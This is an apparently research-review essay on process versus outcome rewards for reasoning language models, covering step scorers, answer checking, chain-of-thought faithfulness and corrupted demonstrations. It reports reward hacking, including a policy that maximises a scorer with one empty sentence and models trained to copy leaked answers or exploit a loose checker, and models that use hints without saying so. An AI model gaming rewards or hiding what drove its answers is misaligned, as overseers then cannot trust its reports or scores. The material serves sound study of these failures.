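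This result weakens the case for paying people to label steps in ordinary mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check and usually depend on the steps. It doesn't show that models learn to find errors from being rewarded for solving problems correctly. When the researchers trained the smaller model to solve problems in the usual way, its score on a recent AIME rose from 53.3 to 55.8 percent, but its score for finding errors fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The outcome-trained judge got much better at finding errors but no better on the AIME. Both kinds of training used only outcomes, but each improved only the skill the model practised.

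Step labels still have two uses that outcomes can't replace. They can teach a judge about steps that are wrong but lead to right answers, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. They can also be used for testing. The weaker model's predictions of the outcome kept improving, so nobody would have noticed its shortcut without labelled errors to test it on.

### Repair and the words of repair

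Models that reason at length often write phrases such as "wait, let me check", but the phrase alone doesn't show that the model checked anything. Rewarding right answers can reinforce such phrases even when no check occurred, along with the reasoning that solved the problem.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often checking changes a reasoning model's answer. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight models and used another model to find every point where a solution had reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the checks after the first possible answer left it unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, checking took up 17 to 48 percent of the text and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

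These figures slightly understate the value of checking. If a model's first answer is right 70 percent of the time, most of its checks have no error to repair. If checking raises accuracy to 73 percent, the number of wrong answers falls by a tenth, which may be worth the extra text. The study also counts only repairs made after the model first reaches an answer, so it misses those made partway through a solution, which is where the models in Ye and colleagues' work made theirs.

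Yet training on text with more checking does help, mostly by improving first answers. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after each answer from the first to the sixth, and trained separate models on equal amounts of each kind of text. Models trained on six answers per solution scored about 4 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and repairing wrong ones for only 0.3. The researchers suspect that checks often take a new route through the same problem, so the model sees several ways to solve it. Critique training also improved first attempts but not self-repair. A developer who sees longer checks and better scores after training could easily assume that the longer checks caused the better scores.

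Several experiments can distinguish real repair from the habit of announcing it. The simplest is to stop the model at its first answer and measure how much accuracy falls. Another is to count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, as Kumar and colleagues did, because a model that changes answers at random will also repair some. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If it ignores its first attempt and starts again, it will turn 40 percent of its wrong answers into right ones, but also 60 percent of its right answers into wrong ones, with no net gain. Real repair should correct more than 40 percent of the wrong answers and leave most of the right ones alone. In a related comparison, the model that Kumar and colleagues trained made better use of extra computation when it revised earlier attempts than when it only made new ones.

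A researcher can also plant errors. She could give a model one solution that reduces 12/24 to 1/4 by striking out the twos, and another that correctly divides top and bottom by 12, and ask it to check both. A model that has only learned to sound careful will probably write similar remarks about each. But the planted errors should resemble the model's own, since Kumar and colleagues found that skill at repairing old mistakes didn't carry over to new ones.

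*Illusions of reflection* (2025) also tests whether the second attempt fails in the same way as the first. This can show that a check was superficial even when the answer changes. For example, the pupil might strike out the twos in 12/24, get 1/4 and write "wait, let me check". If she then rewrites the fraction as 26/52 and strikes out the twos again, she repeats her mistake even though her answer is now 6/5.

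## Steps that satisfy the judge without being sound

A pupil who gets a mark every time she writes "let me check" will write it more often, whether or not she checks anything. The same can happen with any feature that a teacher or a scoring model tends to approve. If the feature is easier to produce than a sound step, training will usually make the feature more common before it makes sound steps more common.

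On hard problems, this effect can be as strong as that of a right answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, none with sound reasoning. Four attempts use confident connecting words such as "therefore", and a scorer with a slight preference for such words gives them 0.3 and the other twelve 0.1. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.087. Under DeepSeek-AI's rule, each of the four gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Four right answers in a group of 16 would produce the same advantages. Because the rule divides by the standard deviation, a small preference counts as much as a large one when nothing else makes the scores in the group differ.

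Scoring mistakes that always favour the same wording add up over thousands of attempts. Random mistakes do less harm because they favour a phrase in one attempt and penalise it in another, so they mostly cancel out.

Feedback on single steps also makes it easier to find an approved answer by guessing. Suppose a problem in a computer tutor has five steps, each with a menu of four choices. A pupil who learns after each choice whether it is right needs 2.5 guesses per step on average, or about 13 for the whole problem. If she learned only whether all five choices were right, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and she would need about 512 guesses on average. VanLehn attributed the benefit of step feedback to a shorter search, but the search is just as short for a pupil who isn't thinking about the steps.

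### Pupils who take the answer from the feedback

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) found that some pupils using a computer tutor "gamed the system" by clicking through the possible answers or asking for hints until the program gave the answer away. Pupils who often did this scored substantially lower on a later test than those who never did, even after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge. No other kind of off-task behaviour was linked to such poor learning. The study was observational, so part of the link may come from pupils who gamed the system because they were already lost.

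Printed teaching programmes had a simpler loophole, since a student could often read the answer before trying the question. Raymond Kulhavy argued in a 1977 review that feedback works mainly by correcting errors, which it can't do for a student who copies. *The Instructional Effect of Feedback in Test-Like Events* (Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and colleagues, 1991) combined 58 results from 40 reports and found that feedback helped more when the materials kept students from looking ahead.

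Even without looking up the answer, a student can answer correctly and skip most of the lesson. This item about fractions is an example: "The digits of 16 stand for 10 + 6. The 6 is part of a sum, so you can't cancel it. Divide top and bottom by 16 instead: 16/64 = 1/__." A student can fill the blank by dividing 64 by 16, without reading the first two sentences. If the blank replaced the word "sum", she would have to read the explanation.

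Skinner wanted steps so small that students could always take them, so a low error rate seemed like a sign of a good programme. Researchers later added a second measure, the "blackout ratio", which is the percentage of the text that one can delete without causing more errors. In *Eye Movements as a Function of Response Contingencies Measured by Blackout Technique*, Doran and Holland (1971) compared two versions of a programme that differed only in which words were missing. Eighteen undergraduates worked through half the material in each version while a camera recorded their eye movements. In the version with the higher blackout ratio, they looked at fewer places and spent less time reading. Students are unlikely to learn an explanation that they skip, but the comparison measured attention and doesn't establish how much less they learned.

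### Benny and the answer key

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes the best-known case of success without understanding. Benny was a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger met while visiting a school to help struggling pupils. Since second grade, Benny had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which children worked alone through a long sequence of small objectives. He was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

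To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then decided where to put the point. He got 1.2 for 2/10 and 1.5 for 5/10. He also got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with that. When he added or multiplied decimals, he gave his answer as many decimal digits as the numbers in the question had in total. This works for multiplication, so he correctly found that 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, but it fails for addition, and he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4.

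Benny needed 80 percent on each test to move on. An aide checked his answers against a key and returned the work to him, so his teacher learned of a problem only if Benny raised it. When he fell short, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The exercises made this easy. Some sets began with a model answer in dotted numerals, which Benny traced before working quickly through the rest. One set asked for the decimal form of numbers like 6 24/100, and a pupil can get 6.24 by copying the digits in order.

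The aide also marked some right answers wrong, because the key listed only one form of each. Benny knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal and that the aide would mark one of them wrong if the key gave the other. He concluded that his rejected answers were generally right answers in the wrong form. So he could believe that 2 + 0.8 is 1.0, that 2 + 8/10 is 2 8/10, and that the two results were the same. He called trying to match the key a "wild goose chase".

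An answer key that rejects valid answers would push a model in reinforcement learning towards the key's preferred form, because the training program applies every score it receives. Benny, by contrast, could decide that a cross didn't count and keep his rule. Benny and the model could both end up producing the expected form without learning why it is right.

Erlwanger worked with Benny in two 45-minute sessions a week over eight weeks. Five weeks later, Benny converted 29/10 and 8/100 correctly but still thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. Measuring things with a tape measure did make him question his rules, because it let him check an answer without the key. He knew that his height of 157.5 centimetres and his friend's height of 145.5 made 303.0 together, but his rule for written sums gave 30.30.

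The programme marked answers to very small exercises, which aren't strictly steps of reasoning, but Benny's case still shows that breaking a subject into small, frequently tested pieces doesn't guarantee understanding, since a pupil can invent a separate rule for each piece. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 253 publications that cite the study. About a quarter of the citations use it to argue that correct answers don't imply understanding. One boy's case is enough to prove that, but not to estimate how many other successful pupils were like him.

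### High scores and almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights under conditions even more favourable to shallow compliance. The model practised on problems from the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a step scorer, and nothing in the training checked the answers. The researchers ran the experiment once with each of two publicly available scorers.

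The first scorer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score after the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 percent. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

The second scorer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0, the maximum, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake. Some of the policies Cheng and colleagues trained on the lowest step score also drifted towards single-step answers.

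To find out how much of the first policy's gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions had averaged 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rewording, the trained model's average fell to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, or 43 percent of the gain.

The other 57 percent of the gain remained after the rewording, but better reasoning is unlikely to explain most of it, since the policy solved almost nothing. It could come from the length of the solutions, for example, or the order in which they present things. The 43 percent is uncertain too, because the researchers don't report rewording the untrained model's solutions. If rewording those had lowered their score by 0.05, style would account for 30 percent of the gain.

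The result also seems to conflict with the same work's finding that rewording has little effect on the scores. The researchers altered thousands of ordinary solutions and measured how the scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the solution or question | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
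| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Two differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The Skywork scorer in the table is a larger version, with 7 billion weights. Also, nobody had optimised the ordinary solutions to score well, whereas the trained policy's solutions came from a long search for whatever the scorer overrates. Wording can have no effect on the scores of typical solutions even if the scorer overrates certain phrases, because typical solutions rarely contain them.

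In the last row of the table, removing the question lowered the Qwen scorer's score for a solution by only 0.07 on average. A scorer whose scores barely depend on the question can't be checking closely whether the solution answers it, which helps explain why a sentence that answers nothing earned the maximum score.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would inflate the scores. One 100-token string raised the small Skywork scorer's average for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 for flawed solutions to new problems. Such strings were largely formatting and connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus". The same method barely affected the larger Skywork scorer and failed on Qwen. Yet Qwen was the scorer that ordinary training exploited within 100 updates, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. The searches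 used only eight solutions to find each string and eight to test it.

The training experiment was also small, and this policy had almost no chance of solving its problems. When no attempt is sound, a scorer can reward only differences in style, as in the example of the 16 attempts. On easier problems, the policy has a real chance to raise its score by reasoning better. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested easier problems with the same Qwen scorer and a policy of the same size. When trained on the product of the step scores alone, the policy solved only 31 percent of a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 71 percent for a policy trained on answers. For a policy with 7 billion weights, the results were nearly equal, at 92.0 percent with step scores and 92.3 percent with answers. The larger policy could already solve most of these problems, so it could probably score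 well easily by writing sound steps.

### Step scorers since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI gave three reasons in 2025 for not using step scorers in its main training run. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Finally, training against a scorer led to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to prevent this would take more computation and complicate the process. The company did find step scorers good at ranking finished solutions, though it thought the benefit small for the extra computation.

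Later in 2025, Shao and colleagues at the same company did train a policy with a learned judge, though this one scored whole proofs. They kept retraining the judge on new proofs as the policy improved, even though the need for retraining had been an argument against step scorers. Automatic labels have also improved, at least in mathematics, where a judge can learn to find wrong steps from outcomes alone.

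Reward hacking remains a problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that step scorers are often better than outcome scorers for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewarding outcomes can work better. They suggest that step scores are noisier, perhaps because there are too few step labels. The difference also makes sense given how the scorers are used. When someone ranks 100 solutions, a scorer's mistakes matter only if one of the 100 happens to trigger them, whereas training makes text that benefits from those mistakes more common with every update.

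### Letting the answer decide when step scores count

One protection is to count step scores only when the final answer is right. Neither the harmless sentence nor elaborate nonsense with a wrong answer would then receive any reward. But as with rewards for answers alone, the policy would learn nothing from a group of attempts if none reached the right answer. A pupil who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 also gets the right answer, 1/4, so penalizing her invalid method still depends on the step scores.

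Agrawal and colleagues tested the opposite rule. Their method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. Each step then gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps, measured against the group average. All-wrong groups were common. Before training, the small policy failed every attempt at 46 percent of the problems in one collection, and one round of ordinary training on answers reduced that only to 40 percent.

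The averages below give equal weight to six sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate without the rule about answers | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

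The rule about answers made the largest difference. It raised the small policy's average from 10.0 to 26.7 percent when the step scores were multiplied together, and from 21.7 to 27.8 percent when each step was credited separately. The gain over training on answers alone is much less certain. More than two-thirds of the small policy's three-point gain came from one of the six sets, and a refined method that used only answers reached 26.6 percent.

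It is a little surprising that this works, because the rule lets the scores control training on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that they agree least with whether the answers are right. Perhaps the other problems keep the policy from exploiting the scorer, since a trick that earns high scores but leads to wrong answers would lose reward whenever some attempts in a group succeed.

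The researchers also prove that their method is unaffected by any trick that raises or scales the scores of all the steps in a group equally. If every attempt at a problem opens with the same flourish and gains equally from it, no attempt gains an advantage. But the proof doesn't cover the period when the policy is still picking up a trick. At first, the trick usually appears in only a few attempts, which score above the group's average, so training reinforces it.

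A second scorer can help detect hacking. In one comparison, both policies got fewer than 2 percent of answers right. The policy trained only on the Qwen scorer's verdicts averaged 0.51 from that scorer but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, which it had not trained on. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 from the Qwen scorer and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. A high score that disappears under a different scorer probably depends on the first scorer's peculiarities. Two scorers with similar training could share a weakness, though, so agreement between them is less informative than disagreement.

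### Teaching a scorer to catch subtler errors

Another remedy is to train the scorer on errors it misses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains two models against each other. A generator takes a correct step from a written solution and tries to add an error that the scorer won't detect. It earns 1 point if the scorer accepts the incorrect step, 0 if the scorer rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The scorer earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Half of the scorer's examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that it still catches old errors while learning new ones.

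The generator's errors became subtler. In a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it ignored a condition in the question, and eventually it took a plain average of probabilities that needed a weighted one. A scorer exposed only to miscounted faces could easily miss the averaging error.

The researchers then used the scorer to train a 12-billion-parameter policy. Its average accuracy over five sets of problems rose from 46.4 percent to 56.9, compared with 49.8 after training on final answers and 52.5 after training with the strongest earlier scorer. Since accuracy rose, the policy can't have been learning only a style that the scorer rewarded. The scorer's advantage over the earlier one was smaller when it was used to select solutions without further training. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points, but their results for each set of problems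 average about 2.3.

The weakest part of their method may be how it decides whether a spoiled step is really wrong. A program compares the step with the reference solution by text similarity, the numbers and names mentioned, and the order of operations. Suppose the reference divides both sides of an equation by 4 and the generator divides them by 2 twice. Both are correct, but the program might label the generator's version an error because the numbers and operations differ. If the scorer rightly accepted it, the generator would earn a point and the scorer would lose one. Enough cases like this would train the scorer to favor the reference's route, like the answer key that rejected Benny's 2/4.

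The scorer still missed some errors. It accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where its conditions didn't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced errors of this kind. A policy trained on the scorer's scores could find such gaps because its text differs from the generator's. One solution would be to keep adding the policy's failed solutions that the scorer rated highly to the scorer's training examples.

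In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) use formal logic instead of comparison with a reference. Their program builds a chain of deductions and checks each one with a symbolic prover, which determines whether a conclusion follows from the given facts and rules. The program then inserts an error and works out the rest of the chain as if the error were true. For example, in a correct chain, Tom is a cat and all cats are mammals, so Tom is a mammal and therefore warm-blooded. In the altered chain, the conclusion that Tom is a mammal is replaced with "Tom is a reptile", and the next step validly deduces that he is cold-blooded. The prover confirms that "Tom is a reptile" doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so the position of the first error is certain.

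Finally, a language model turns both chains into ordinary prose with the same names and background. This matters for reward hacking because the sound and unsound versions then look alike, even in tone, so a scorer has to learn to tell them apart by their reasoning.

When Chi and Wang used scorers trained on such pairs to choose among eight solutions to each logic problem, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 with one model and from 0.57 to 0.62 with another. The improvement carried over only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find wrong steps, training on 20,000 examples raised one model's score from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, far below the best judges described in the previous section. The errors in the training pairs also came from a fixed set of templates. Chi and Wang did not use the scorers to train a policy, so the scorers' resistance to reward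 hacking is still untested.

### What a proof checker can certify

A proof checker such as Lean, from which *LeanPRM* took its labels, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules, so confident wording makes no difference. But many valid steps are useless, so a policy rewarded for each valid line could write 16 = 16 repeatedly, much as the policy trained on the Qwen scorer settled on a sentence that contained no errors. Rewarding only a complete proof of the required theorem prevents this, but it brings back the difficulties of outcome feedback on problems that the policy rarely solves.

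Someone also has to translate the problem into the checker's language. If the translation leaves out a condition or adds a contradictory one, the checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Reasoning in ordinary prose needs translation at every step, usually by another language model, which can misread a vague step as a sound one.

A checker can even approve the pupil's work on 16/64. If she writes "16/64 = 1/4", the checker will confirm the line because it is true, regardless of how she got there. Chi and Wang had a similar problem. When they inserted a rule applied in the wrong direction, the conclusion could still be compatible with the facts, so they checked the rule's direction separately. To catch the pupil's mistake, a teacher would also have to formalise her method, as the claim that striking out a digit shared by the top and bottom never changes a fraction's value.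 The checker could then refute that claim with 12/24.

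## Approved steps on which the answer does not depend

A pupil can strike out the sixes in 16/64 in her head to get 1/4, and then write, "16 goes into both numbers, so 16/64 = 1/4." A careful teacher, a trained scorer and a proof checker would all approve her work because every written step is sound. But she got the answer by striking out the sixes, and feedback on her written steps can't correct a method that doesn't appear in them.

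A language model can take a similar shortcut, because it computes its answer from the question as well as its own written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the information that decides the answer passes through the written text, and unfaithful when that information goes directly from the question to the answer. Reading the text doesn't reveal which happened, so researchers alter the text or the question and see whether the answer changes.

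### Three tests on 16/64

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 in four steps. It notes that 64 is 4 × 16, concludes that 16 divides both numbers, divides them to get 1 and 4, and writes 1/4.

To cut the reasoning short, a tester stops the model after each step and makes it answer at once. If the probability of 1/4 is 0.95 after the first step and stays there, the later steps added nothing. If it is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95 after the four steps, the answer took shape as the model wrote. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn such measurements into one score. At each cut they compare the probability p with the final probability q:

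distance = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The score is the average distance over all the cuts. Measured in bits, it is 0 for the first model and 0.33 for the second. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the first model struck out digits, since it may simply have remembered a well-known fraction. It does mean that the model didn't need its written division this time.

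Another test is to corrupt a step, as the teacher did by changing the pupil's 2/8 to 2/7. If the model continues from the false line, it relied on that line. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also removes everything after the corrupted step, since the model could otherwise copy the right value from a later line. This test and the previous one can give different results. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting the text tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A model that could have answered without any steps might still follow an incorrect step.

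The tester adds a hint to the question, such as "the answer key gives 1/5". If the model switches its answer from 1/4 to 1/5 but its reasoning mentions only a division, the hint changed the answer without appearing in the explanation.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9 percent of the time when it was an answer the user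 suggested, but 35.5 percent when it was an answer the tester had attributed to the model itself.

These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model is more likely to mention it. A model's overall faithfulness score therefore depends on how often the hints were right.

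The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The makers of many of the newest models show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't test those models in quite the same way.

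Requiring a model to name a hint may also be too strict a test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes a question about whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. A model first reasoned that the coin would sink, and answered no. After a hint that a professor favoured yes, it reasoned that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answered yes. It never mentioned the professor, but the hint may have changed its answer by changing its written steps, in which case the answer did depend on them. A reader of those steps still couldn't tell why the argument had changed.

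Training can produce answers that depend even less on the steps. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately built loopholes into the rewards for math problems. In one version, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. One trained model worked through a problem about arranging books, reached 115,200, and put a minus sign in front of it. In another version, the question contained the right answer, disguised as the problem's ID number, and the model learned to copy it while writing out a solution.

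The researchers then cut each solution at several points and measured how early the model could earn the reward. For the copied answers, this method detected cheating with a score near 1.0, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A much larger model that read the full solutions scored about 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, the method scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. Someone who judges only whether the steps look right would miss most of these cases.

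### When the answer needs the reasoning

The loopholes gave the models an easier route to the reward than solving the problem. An ordinary task can also provide an easier route if a model can learn to answer it without writing anything down. Yu and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 40 tasks, such as puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, and rewarded only its answers. Accuracy generally improved, but the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 tasks. In 18, it ended below 0.1 on the scale from the fraction example.

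They also trained copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning had ended up both unimportant and uninformative, these copies did about as well as those that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The model had apparently kept writing steps on some tasks because the format required them. This agrees with the finding in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot do well without it.

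Yu and colleagues measured informativeness by removing the answer from the reasoning, giving the reasoning to a second model, and checking whether that model reached the same answer with and without the question. On eight of the worst tasks, they first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions from a stronger model, then rewarded its answers as before. Without the worked solutions, the answer's dependence on the steps ended near 0.05 and accuracy ended near 30 percent. With 64 worked solutions, dependence reached about 0.4, and the second model could follow the reasoning about 65 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets of solutions. The worked solutions contained no final answers, so the model had to learn something from the steps.

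Adding the dependence score to the reward also worked, without lowering accuracy. But a model could earn that reward by answering badly when someone cuts its reasoning short, so a developer who trains on this score should check the result by corrupting steps rather than removing them.

None of this directly compares process feedback with outcome feedback. The closest comparison comes from *GRACE* (2026), which uses "faithful" differently, to mean that each step is true to a supplied document. Rewarding a model with 1.7 billion weights only for its answers improved the answers but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both the answers and the score, and two larger models also gained. Palandye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward more directly but measured whether the reasoning was valid. The model they rewarded only for matching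 reference steps had 64 percent matching steps, compared with 77 percent for the model rewarded for answers. An experiment that trained one copy of a model on steps and another on answers, then corrupted the steps of both, would be much more informative.

### Reasoning borrowed from another problem

If approved steps help because of their content, a model trained on irrelevant steps should do badly. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program solved each maze and recorded every square it considered, with the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. The researchers trained small models from scratch to write this record and then the path. They trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but with each record taken from a different maze.

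They then trained the models further, rewarding only correct paths. The table shows how many new mazes of the same kind each model solved.

| What the model imitated | Mazes without loops | After rewards | Mazes with random walls | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Correct records, then paths | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
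| Records from other mazes, then paths | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models trained on borrowed records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did better than the models trained on correct ones. Further training with rewards for paths did not reliably make the records more valid. In the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls, 81.1 percent of correct paths came with valid records before this training and 43.4 percent after it. In the model trained on correct records of mazes without loops, the share rose slightly, from 97.1 to 98.2 percent.

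One plausible explanation is that writing anything at length gives a model more computation before it has to answer. A model with correct records may also learn to copy the path from its record, so an error in the record leads to an error in the path. A model with borrowed records has to find the path from the maze itself. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning, because replacing only some of the records lowered accuracy and replacing all of them restored it.

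A later experiment with arithmetic limits this finding. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated word problems with up to 15 operations, the same kind of problems that Ye and colleagues used in their work on mistakes in training text. A program can identify exactly which quantities each solution needs, so it can check every step.

| Reasoning in the training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
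|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10 percent scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

On long problems, the model trained on other problems' reasoning did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15 percent. Its 81.7 percent came from short problems, and it solved nearly all of those with up to four operations. It could apparently work those out internally, but needed to write down intermediate results for longer ones. Mild scrambling did not reduce accuracy, although none of the resulting solutions passed the check, so steps can be useful without being well formed.

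Even the model trained only on correct reasoning produced unsound steps as problems got harder. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of its right answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of these had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues stress that they tested whether the text was valid, and the model's internal computation could be sound even when the text isn't.

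### Form and content

These models were trained from scratch. Demonstrations may need to provide something different for a large model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 long solutions with correct answers, damaged them in various ways, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on each version. Results are averages over four mathematics tests.

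| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Replaced by solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half the digits randomised | 64.2% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |
| Every step replaced by one from elsewhere | 44.5% |

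The results support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does. With half the digits wrong, a reader can still see what each step is for, and the model could already calculate. Training with every digit randomised left the model performing far worse than no training. Solutions with wrong answers also contain many correct steps. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model when to try another approach or check a result. It could learn this despite faulty arithmetic, but not from steps in random order.

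Training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted produced a clear case of shallow compliance. The model used words of reflection 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell from 56.7 to 53.5 percent.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, asked whether reinforcement learning can repair what a model learns from bad demonstrations. They trained a one-billion-weight model on school word problems with 361 mixtures of realistic errors, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. With imitation alone, the model solved 43.6 percent of problems when the demonstrations were correct and 13.8 percent when every one was corrupt. After reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, it solved about 60 percent with every mixture. With reinforcement learning and no demonstrations,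 it solved only 35 percent.

Eight three-line examples of wrong addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, were enough to bring the final result to 69.3 percent, while eight examples of correct addition led to only 60.9 percent. It is hard to see why wrong sums should teach form better than right ones, so the gap suggests that luck plays a large part in single runs. These results are therefore weak evidence that the form of the steps is all a model needs before reinforcement learning. The finding that rewards made up for corrupt demonstrations is much better supported, because it held across all 361 mixtures. It concerned problems that the model could sometimes solve by chance, and the rewards came from a reliable answer key.

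### Whether imitation only memorises

Misra and colleagues' results fit a popular slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). The paper compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates worked examples, with reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, the model had to make 24 from four playing cards. During training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the question stated the new rule. For example, a king, a 7, a 5 and a 2 add up to 24 under the old rule but 27 under the new one, where a solution is 7 × 5 − 13 + 2.

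Reinforcement learning and further imitation started from the same model, which solved 11.5 percent of problems under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0 percent, while imitation lowered it to 3.4 percent. In a navigation task described in words, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The share of correct moves rose from 80.8 to 91.8 percent with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3 percent with imitation.

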